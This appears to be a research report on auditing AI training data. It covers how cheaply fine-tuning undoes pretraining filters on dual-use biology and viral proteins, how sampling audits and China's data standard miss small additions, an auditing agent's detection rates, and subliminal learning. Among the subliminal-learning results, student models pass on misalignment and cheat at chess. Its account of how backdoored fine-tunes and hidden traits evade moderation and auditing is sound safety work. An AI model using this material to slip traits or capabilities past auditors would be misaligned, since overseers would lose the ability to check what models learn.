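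O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did poorly on questions about dual-use biology (research that could serve both medicine and weapons) but lost no unrelated abilities. The questions are harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, the models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pre-training have often failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering lasted more than ten times as long as those in this comparison.

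That gap is good evidence that teaching a model something new takes more data than eliciting what it already knows. A safeguard added after pre-training is meant to suppress knowledge that the model still has, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. A model whose pre-training data was filtered has to learn the material. Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of these models' pre-training data.

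O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information they had not learned when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A training-data audit has nothing to inspect in that case, because no training takes place.

Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter, which removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any. After filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

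They then compared filtering with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to suppress a subject. Before any fine-tuning, the unlearned model was substantially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones. Yet at the largest size, the model trained with medical words removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered one. An inspector who looked only at the starting scores would have judged that the unlearned model knew less medicine. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned one, so a crude filter may leave a model that is almost as easy to teach the subject as one that was trained on everything and then unlearned it.

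In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make a missing subject harder to teach. They filtered out medical documents and, at intervals during pre-training, also trained the model to assign lower probability to some of those documents. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's predictions on such papers, compared with 0.10 million for a model of the same size after document filtering alone.

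That last figure, 100,000 tokens, looks like too little text to teach a model medicine. It is about twenty papers of 5,000 tokens each, whereas the filter had removed a fifth of the training text. The model probably improved its predictions by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, much as other models pick up the format of an answer. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning models of their two largest sizes well past this point, and those that had undergone suppression still did worse on medical questions than those with document filtering alone.

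### Giving a protein model its viruses back

Biological models allow a cleaner test because developers have left viral sequences out of the training data of some of them, hoping to make them less useful for designing dangerous viruses. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings.

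Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured what it takes to undo pretraining data filtering. The team, led from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on the full set of roughly 50 million protein sequences, and others on data with viral proteins removed. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, for a total of 4.8% of the sequences.

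Filtering harmed the larger models most. One test compares a model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. It made no measurable difference to the 8-million-parameter model, because the small models had learned little about viruses even without filtering. Performance on other proteins hardly changed at any size.

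The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the roughly 435,000 viral sequences they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it did as well as an unfiltered model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned. The 3-billion-parameter model took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, to match the unfiltered model at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. At 4 US dollars an hour, that costs 47 to 79 dollars. Recovering the ability to rank mutations cost about 16 to 24 dollars at the same rate.

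The original training run would have cost about 19,000 dollars at this rate, so restoring the missing subject cost less than half a percent as much. However, scores on a few tests stayed below the unfiltered model's, and the medium-sized model became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. The team trained only one model of each kind, so the differences between sizes are less certain than the overall result.

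The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. It would have to increase greatly, though, because even a hundred times the highest estimate is only about 8,000 dollars.

They also estimate that the longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance*, at 10,000 steps, cost around 50 dollars each. They describe this as how much training the models needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as how much the models resisted. On either reading, someone could easily afford to train for longer.

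Neither estimate includes the cost of finding suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it may not be reasonable for other subjects. Their tests measure general skill with viral proteins, and the researchers make no claim about how much that skill would help someone do harm.

### Better at viruses without any viral data

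An appendix to the same study has a result that is more awkward for an auditor. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models to rank mutations, using laboratory measurements called assays. They used two versions of the training data, only one of which included any viral assays, and then tested the models on viral assays that were in neither version.

The filtered model improved considerably even without viral assays in its training data. The table shows average correlations, with the unfiltered model's scores calculated by adding the reported gaps to the filtered model's scores.

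| | Before fine-tuning | After non-viral assays only | After mixed assays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.141 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Unfiltered model | 0.257 | 0.305 | 0.299 |
| Gap between them | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.063 |

The size of this effect depends on whether the filtered model is compared with the unfiltered model before or after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one. Training on non-viral assays raised its score by 0.073, which closes 63% of that gap, or 82% with viral assays in the mixture. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model. If both models receive it, the gap only narrows to 0.091, or by about a fifth.

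The narrowing by a fifth better measures how much the training repaired the damage from filtering. Most of the improvement probably came from the model getting better at ranking mutations in general, and little from new knowledge of viruses. The 63% is more relevant to someone who downloads the filtered model, because that person doesn't care where the improvement comes from. Training on data with no viral assays brought the model most of the way to the performance the filter was supposed to prevent.

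The effect was smaller on another collection of viral assays, which the researchers restricted to proteins unrelated to any viral protein in the training data. On this collection, fine-tuning the filtered model on non-viral assays alone closed 33% of the gap, again measured against the unfiltered model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it on the mixture closed 51%.

This kind of improvement also requires a model that has already learned the general properties of proteins. Filtering removed the viral sequences, but the model still trained on 47 million non-viral ones. Viral proteins are made of the same amino acids and follow the same physical laws, so the remaining data still covered what they have in common with other proteins.

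### How far a few sequences carry

If training on some viruses also improves performance on others, someone can restore a missing subject without all of the missing data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested this on Evo 2, an open model that predicts DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data.

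In two tests, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viruses from a single genus (a group of similar species) and held back one species. Within 50 training steps, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pre-training. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, which costs about $3 at the rate Maiwald and colleagues use.

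Generalising to a genus that the model hadn't seen was much harder. In one case, the researchers held back a genus and trained the model on the rest of its family. After 1,000 steps, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about what comes next, had fallen by about 20%, but it still predicted that genus less well than harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement.

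So the amount of data needed depends on how different the new material is from what the model has already learned. Wei and colleagues don't find the result for species surprising, because species in one genus usually have similar genomes. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that removing some families of viruses from pre-training mainly hurt the model's performance on those families and had little effect on the others.

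Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans. Fine-tuning raised its average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. It took 28.9 hours on an H100 and cost about 116 dollars at the same rate. These correlations aren't directly comparable with those for the protein models, because Wei and colleagues ignore the sign of each one. A partly backwards ranking therefore counts in the model's favour here but against it in the other study.

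The baselines differ as well. Measuring what share of a lost ability fine-tuning restores requires an unfiltered version of the same model, and none was available for Evo 2. Wei and colleagues instead compared the fine-tuned model with ESM-2, a protein model with a different design, and found that its score came close to ESM-2's. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same problem with another Evo 2 experiment, by Black and colleagues (2025), in which fine-tuning on excluded viral genomes improved some dual-use abilities.

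Evo 2 may also have learned more from its filtered training data than its developers intended. Wei and colleagues report that, before any fine-tuning, they could predict mutation effects from the model's internal activity about as well as a model trained without filtering could. If they are right, the model had already learned something relevant from other organisms, and part of what looked like teaching was elicitation.

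### Comparing the costs

For the studies that report the amount of further training in tokens, the results vary widely:

| Filtered model | Measure | Further training | Share of pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering only | Matches unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, with suppression | Matches unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |
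| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Resists fine-tuning on questions about dual-use biology | Up to 300 million tokens | 0.05% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Matches unfiltered model's predictions of viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25% to 0.4% |

The lowest and highest shares differ by a factor of at least 500, partly because the measures differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers without learning to answer a medical question. The subjects also differ in how much a model can learn about them from other data. General training text covers many of the ideas in medicine, while one family of viral proteins may have little in common with another.

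The studies differ on how model size affects the amount of further training needed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less further training as a proportion of their pre-training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite when they measured predictions of viral proteins. They had expected larger models to catch up on fewer tokens. The larger models did learn faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind.

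Despite this spread, teaching appears to need far more material than elicitation does. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on more than twenty times as many tokens as the LIMO dataset could contain. Restoring a model's ability with viral proteins took about 435,000 sequences, compared with LIMO's 817 examples. The ratios are only rough because the studies covered different subjects and used different tests.

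The total number of tokens processed is a less reliable guide, because the run on the sail problem may have used several times as many tokens as restoring the protein model did. The two cases differ in how much new information someone had to supply from outside, which for the sail problem was a few sentences and an answer.

Teaching was still cheap where researchers calculated the price. Once they had the sequences, restoring the 3-billion-parameter protein model's skill with viral proteins cost less than 80 dollars. For someone with a filtered model and no data, obtaining the data could be harder than the training, which is why Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to it.

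## Would counting or sampling the data reveal the addition?

A volume audit is useful only if a training run that adds a capability is large enough to measure. The experiments on LIMO, *Deep Ignorance* and the protein models show how such runs compare in size with the earlier training.

The LIMO comparison again assumes 10,000 tokens per example, and it assumes the model was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the K2 flagship. O'Brien and colleagues report both totals in *Deep Ignorance*.

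Maiwald and colleagues give the cost of restoring their largest protein model's skill with viral proteins in exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). A standard rule of thumb estimates the computation for pre-training in the same unit:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to change the parameters. With 3 billion parameters and 315 billion tokens, $C$ is about 5,670 exaFLOP.

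| Model | Pre-training | Added training | Added share (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 15 trillion tokens (assumed) | 8.2 million tokens (assumed) | 0.00005%, or 1 part in 1.8 million |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 550 billion tokens | 305 million tokens | 0.055%, or 1 part in 1,800 |
| Protein model | 5,670 exaFLOP (estimated) | 14 to 24 exaFLOP | 0.25% to 0.42%, or 1 part in 240 to 400 |

LIMO's added training would be only one part in 110,000 even if every example filled the 16,384-token limit that Ye and colleagues set and the model went through the whole set ten times.

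The share also predicts the effect poorly. LIMO has by far the smallest share in the table, yet its model's AIME score rose by 40 points. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* largely resisted a share about a thousand times as large. A volume audit with a threshold between these two shares would miss LIMO's training, which worked, and flag the *Deep Ignorance* training, which mostly failed.

A dataset's measured size depends on whether the auditor counts tokens processed in training or tokens stored in files. The 305 million tokens come from two passes over 24,453 documents, so the stored files hold only about half that many.

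### Measuring the computation

An auditor might estimate a developer's total computation from the number of hours its chips ran. The estimate depends on what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached, which Maiwald and colleagues assume is 34%. Restoring the protein model's skill added at most 0.42% to its computation, so if the 34% were off by 0.14 percentage points, the estimate would change by as much as the entire run. An auditor who had only the total couldn't tell that error from the extra training.

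A log of separate jobs would be more useful, because it would show the run as a job of 12 to 20 hours on one H100. But a job that small is easy to overlook among routine work, and its log entry might not state its purpose. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used about 2,880 chip-hours just to filter their training data (a day and a half on 80 H100s), while their fine-tuning attacks took about 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two H200s).

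A threshold low enough to flag these runs would also flag much ordinary fine-tuning. The EU's threshold for modified models, a third of the original model's training computation, is about 80 times the highest share in the table.

### What to count in reinforcement learning

Dataset size is an even poorer measure in reinforcement learning, where the model writes most of its own training text. Wang and colleagues copied the sail problem 128 times to fill a batch and stored the copies as a new dataset. An auditor would count 128 rows, or 1 after removing duplicates.

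An auditor could count several other things instead. The table gives the figures for the sail run up to its best score.

| What the auditor counts | Sail run | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems | 1 | Nearly all the text the model trained on |
| Rollouts | 1.9 million | What they contain and which ones earned a reward |
| Reward programs | 1 | How many problems the program checked, and any training without a reward |
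| Computation for the updates | Up to 53 exaFLOP (arithmetic) | What the model learned |

The number of training problems is a bad predictor of what a model gains. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 48.0% before this training. Training on the single problem that worked best in mathematics raised the score to 55.8%. Training on 7,500 problems raised it to 51.6%, and training on 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. All three trained models had nearly the same average score in mathematics.

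Counting rollouts gives a much better estimate of the run's size. But the model writes 1,024 answers per step whether the dataset contains one problem or 1,209, so an auditor can't tell the two apart from the count. The auditor would need to see the rollouts themselves, which the developer may not have kept.

A count of reward programs would also be the same for both datasets, since one program can compare any final answer with the stored answer. The count would be zero for the training without a reward, which improved the small model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by similar amounts.

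The 53 exaFLOP figure comes from the rule of thumb, assumes that every answer reached the 3,072-token limit, and leaves out the computation for writing the answers. On the same assumptions, the updates in the 20-step run on a number-theory problem took at most 0.6 exaFLOP, yet that run's gain on MATH500 was only about ten points smaller than the sail run's.

An auditor should still ask for the number of rollouts and the amount of compute used. These figures can show that a training run was substantial even if its dataset contained only one problem, but they don't show whether the run changed anything important.

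### The chance of drawing an added example

When a dataset is too large to read, an auditor can read a random sample. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the items belongs to the addition. A single random draw misses the addition with probability $1-f$, and $n$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of drawing at least one added item is therefore

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

The formula treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the dataset. All the figures in the next table are calculated from this formula for a sample of 4,000 items.

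| Added items | Expected number in the sample | Chance of drawing at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 817 in a million | 3.3 | 96% | 3,700 |
| 100 in a million | 0.4 | 33% | 30,000 |
| 817 in a billion | 0.003 | 0.3% | 3.7 million |

Sampling is almost certain to find the same 817 examples in one dataset and miss them in another. At one minute per item, reading 3.7 million items would take one person about thirty years of full-time work.

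An auditor who can sample the fine-tuning data separately from the pre-training data is much more likely to find the added examples. If the fine-tuning set contains only the 817 examples, every draw is one of them. The auditor might even be able to read them all, but at 10,000 tokens each, they come to about six million words, or roughly ten weeks of full-time reading.

### Drawing an example is not recognising it

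The formula gives the chance that an added example is somewhere in the sample. The audit succeeds only if the reader also notices that there is something special about it. If the reader recognises each added example with probability $r$, the chance of recognising at least one is

$$1 - (1-rf)^n$$

If a million items include 817 added ones, a reader who checks a random sample of 4,000 has a 96% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognise every added item they see. The chance falls to 28% if they recognise one in ten, and to 3% if they recognise one in a hundred.

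False alarms make this worse. A reader who wrongly flags 1% of ordinary items would raise about 40 false alarms in the sample. The sample contains only about three added examples, so even if the reader recognised all three, more than 90% of the flags would be wrong.

Finding a worked mathematics problem in the sample wouldn't reveal the addition, because such problems wouldn't be unusual there. Ye and colleagues put the amount of data Llama 3 used for mathematical reasoning at 3.7 trillion tokens. If a pre-training set of 15 trillion tokens contained that much mathematics, and all its items were equally long, about 1,000 of the 4,000 sampled items would be mathematics even without the addition.

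### China's sampling standard

China has a detailed national standard for sampling training data, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued in 2025 by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public.

Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it must assess a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It must sample the data again after collecting it, and must not train on data from any source that exceeds the same limit. The standard lists 29 kinds of prohibited content, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, discrimination, and violations of copyright or privacy.

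An appendix suggests how an assessor can check compliance. It is there "for reference", but its numbers are specific:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The company's records of its source checks | 10% of the records | No use of sources above the 5% limit |
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% of items acceptable |
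| Content, with keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data of each type | 98% of items acceptable |

The figures for content also appear in an earlier document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Under that document, a company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and then submit the report when it registered its service.

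It is uncertain how closely companies follow these rules. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, doubts whether companies rushing to develop new models will heed them. A companion standard covers pre-training and fine-tuning data, but CSET had not found a public copy of its final text by December 2025.

The design has strengths for its own purpose. Its definition of training data includes fine-tuning data, and companies must filter all of it, not just a sample, before training. They must also record where the data came from and repeat their safety assessment after an important update to a model.

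A sample of 4,000 is also large enough to distinguish a dataset with 3% prohibited content from one with 5%. To meet the 96% pass mark, the sample can contain at most 160 unacceptable items. A dataset with 5% unacceptable items would have an expected 200 in the sample and only about a 0.2% chance of passing. A dataset with 3% would have an expected 120 and would almost always pass.

Finding a small addition is a different task. Suppose the authorities banned the 817 mathematics examples and an assessor could recognise every one. If the dataset had a million items, the assessor would expect to find about three of the examples in the sample. The limit is 160, so the dataset would pass unless it had a lot of other prohibited content. It would need 40,000 banned items to reach the 4% limit on those alone.

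Checking each source separately reduces this dilution. If the 817 examples came from a separate source, the company would have to sample that source, however large the rest of the dataset was. An assessor who later reviewed the minimum 10% of records would have a one-in-ten chance of opening that source's record. But the company would already have checked the source by then, and should have rejected the examples if they were prohibited.

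The automated check, which is larger still, would almost certainly sample some of the 817 examples but flag none of them. A random 10% of the data would include about 82, even if the examples were spread through a billion items. The keywords and classifiers are designed to detect prohibited content, and a correct solution to a geometry problem contains none.

The standard does have a category for data that adds capabilities. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China define functional data annotation as annotation used to train models "to acquire the capability to complete specific tasks". A set of worked solutions seems to fit this definition. The company must manually sample every batch of such data, but the standard sets no minimum sample size. The company must annotate the batch again if the sample contains mistakes, and discard the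 batch if the sample contains illegal or unhealthy content.

Neither test determines what capability the data adds or how strong it will be. The check on safety annotation, which trains a model to give safer answers, is stricter because a reviewer must approve every item.

The rules for functional annotation also call for accuracy and diversity. The LIMO data would probably do well on both, because Ye and colleagues selected their examples for correct answers and a range of topics. The sail problem might fall short on accuracy if its recorded answer, which is slightly wrong, counts as an annotation. The company would then have to correct the answer, which would have little effect on the training.

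The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to the risk that people could use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But its tests for training data cover the same kinds of prohibited content as the later standard and don't measure what a model could learn to do.

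## Can an auditor tell from the data's content what it will teach?

Suppose the auditor has the complete fine-tuning set and enough time to read all of it, so they won't miss the added examples by reading only a sample. They still have to predict, from the text alone, how training on it will change a model.

### Thirteen fine-tunes and one agent

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent and measured its success with the training data alone and with other tools added, which gives some idea of how much an auditor can learn from reading the data. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. It could view training examples one at a time, question the original and tuned models, run a test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to what it had found in the data, write code, and ask for a summary of the whole dataset. It audited each of the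 eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times with each combination of tools.

The harmful datasets were designed to be hard to spot. Some used coded text, some tied the bad behaviour to a particular instruction or trigger, one mixed a few bad examples into many good ones, and one consisted of number sequences that a misaligned model had written. OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks examples individually, flagged nothing in most of these datasets. In the mixed dataset, it flagged some of the good examples, including a passage about why people fear death, but none of the bad ones. Checking examples individually has a proven limit, because a dataset can be harmful as a whole even if every example in it is harmless.

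The table gives the percentage of harmful audits in which the agent raised an alarm, at three false positive rates:

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| View data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| View data, question models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| View data, question models, summary | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| View data, question models, adapted test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| View data, question models, adapted test, summary | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
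| All of these, and writing code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The first two columns are erratic because they allow at most one false alarm. A couple of very high scores for harmless models can push the threshold above the scores of most harmful models, which presumably happened in the fifth row. The last column is steadier. In that column, the agent catches 43% of the harmful cases by viewing the data and 60% with the full set of tools, so viewing the data achieves about 70% of the full detection rate.

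The summary tool helped because the agent's audits were short. The mixed dataset had 10 bad examples among 1,000, and an audit lasted around 20 steps. If the agent had spent all 20 steps viewing random examples, it would have had an 18% chance of seeing a bad one. To make the summary, a smaller model read the dataset 100 examples at a time and copied out anything suspicious, then a second instance of that model condensed the notes. With this tool, the agent caught the mixed dataset, which it had mostly missed before.

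Some harmless datasets also got high scores. One contained insecure code meant for teaching, which someone could misuse. Another was a general collection of instructions and answers, and training on even that data can weaken a model's refusals. An agent that adapts its test may also get a harmful answer from a harmless model and then count that answer as evidence.

Repeating an audit can catch more harmful fine-tunes. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each fine-tune, then had an eleventh agent review the transcripts and investigate further. When the agents had only the data and the two models, this method caught 49.4% of the harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit costs about a dollar and the average fine-tune in the study cost $120, so a provider could afford ten audits.

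### Useful examples look like lessons

These figures measure harm, not added capabilities. The agent's instructions reserve the lowest scores, 0 to 2, for models that respond appropriately and show no worrying change in behaviour. A model that became much better at competition mathematics and still refused harmful requests would fit that description. Of the harmless datasets, the one on proteins and disease is closest to a sensitive capability, and it got high scores only because the agent thought it taught false medical information.

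Someone could rewrite the agent's instructions to ask about capabilities instead. The agent would easily recognise that the 817 LIMO examples teach competition mathematics, but the exercises in any good textbook do too. The auditor would have to distinguish the one collection that adds 40 points from the many that add little.

An auditor can't tell from the text alone what it will teach, since the same 817 examples helped an older model far less. The subject of the data can also be misleading. Training on the DNA problem improved biology scores even without the problem's biology, and training on non-viral proteins made a model better with viral ones.

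A fair test would give an agent several datasets and ask it which ones sharply raise a model's score, but Egler and colleagues didn't run one.

### A preference hidden in numbers

An auditor can at least name the subject of worked problems. But in subliminal learning, a model trained on data generated by another model picks up a trait of that model, even though the data has no visible connection to the trait.

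Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use the standard version of the 2025 experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They delete any reply that refers to cats, then fine-tune a student model, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names cats more than it did before fine-tuning.

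The effect can be large. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, training on number lists from a teacher model that favored owls made student models choose owls 48 percentage points more often.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait, with $\Delta$ small. On any input, the outputs of the two models differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is about $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

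$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is never negative, whatever the input. Copying the teacher on number lists therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and those weights also determine what the student says about animals. The argument covers only one small step, so we can't use it to predict how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

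A teacher that is given an instruction only in its prompt has the same weights as the student. But Blank and colleagues found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that students imitate their teachers' individual activations rather than anything related to meaning.

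In Egler and colleagues' test, the agent caught the number sequences from the misaligned model less often than any other dataset. When it did catch them, it often did so for a poor reason. The prompts asked for numbers only, and the agent suspected an attempt to bypass the model's refusals.

### Models with different origins

The theorem applies only if the two models start from the same weights, and the early experiments found no transfer between unrelated models. That would reassure a developer who buys training data from another company.

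Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared origin matters. They used Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions with different random starting weights, different orders of training data, or both. They trained thousands of students on number lists and compared them with controls, which had trained on lists from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference than every control, and how much these students gained:

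| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

So a shared origin makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Most gains between the least related models were tiny, though the largest was 61.1 points. These models have only 160 million parameters, and the result may not hold for large ones.

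In the Pythia models, much of the preference came from how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that kept only the teacher's frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. An auditor could easily count the numbers, but would need lists from an unbiased model for comparison to see anything unusual. Even then, the counts wouldn't reveal that the trait was a love of elephants.

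They also tested a kind of training that leaves even less in the text for an auditor to find. The student writes its own continuations of ordinary documents and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher supplies only those probabilities, so every word of the text comes from the student or the original document. A few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. An auditor who asks only for the text would miss the probabilities, which carry the preference.

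Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a by-product of training with adapters. But Tang and colleagues produced it without adapters by retraining all the weights of a Pythia model.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues had the teacher paraphrase ordinary sentences because many developers train on text that a model has rewritten, while few train on lists of numbers.

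Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify things. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word related to dolphins. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model given no such instruction.

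The transfer was strong for only two of the five animals. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points. With other teachers, the preference rose by 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. A 3.6-point rise for owls was not statistically significant.

The content made no visible difference even when it contradicted the trait. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, its student still gained 18.1 points. With eagles, paraphrased insults passed on the trait slightly better than neutral sentences did.

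Gisler and colleagues looked for clues that the filters might have missed. In sets of 10,000 paraphrases each, the word "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin lover's and once in the others, and every use fitted its sentence. They didn't have people check the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. Still, an auditor who read the whole set would find 10,000 accurate sentences about topics such as microscopes.

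An auditor who tests the finished model may also look for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher model whose favourite colour was emerald could increase a student model's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons with colours, animals and cities, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

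### Capabilities can transfer too

Most experiments on subliminal learning transfer preferences or personality traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer capabilities and partly succeeded.

One task was to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 27.3% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 39,600 counting problems and then had it answer thousands of everyday instructions. They removed everything that mentioned letters or spelling, which left 11,000 answers. A fresh copy trained on those answers got 44.1% of the counting problems right. A control copy trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts got 26.6%.

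With a different adapter setup, the student reached 59.8%, compared with its teacher's 95.2%. The two sets of answers in the first experiment differ only in which model wrote them. Only one set improved counting, by 17 points, and it's hard to see how a reader could tell which.

The model could already count letters some of the time, so this training elicited an ability it already had. Teaching it a new ability was harder. Dubiński and colleagues created a small neural network with random weights and asked the model to predict its four outputs from four inputs, a task the model couldn't have met in pre-training. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this, and its predictions then explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data.

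The student did this well only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the next token. When it trained on the text alone, it learned to reply with four numbers but did no better than always giving the average. The effect was weaker with two other random networks.

A different model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, gained nothing from the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5% on letter counting after training on them and 9.3% after training on the original Qwen model's answers. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

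Dubiński and colleagues also used number lists alone to pass on a tendency to cheat at chess. Student models trained on a cheating teacher's lists hacked the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

They call their results an existence proof and don't claim that such transfer matters in practice. Such transfer is a poor way to add a capability on purpose, because direct training works much better and the method needs a teacher that already has the skill. The more realistic concern is a developer that trains each model on text from the previous one, because a skill or habit could pass between them without anyone choosing to train it.

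### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

If the content of the examples doesn't reveal their effect, an auditor might try to measure the effect of each one. Training data attribution estimates how much a given example contributed to a given behaviour. The simplest method that Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested gives each training example $z$ the score

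$$\cos\big(\nabla L(z),\, \nabla L(q)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a response that shows the behaviour, such as naming dogs as a favourite animal. Each gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction of weight change that makes that text less likely, and training moves the weights the opposite way. A high score means that training on the example also makes the behaviour more likely. A more elaborate method, EK-FAC, also accounts for how sensitive the model is to weight changes in different directions.

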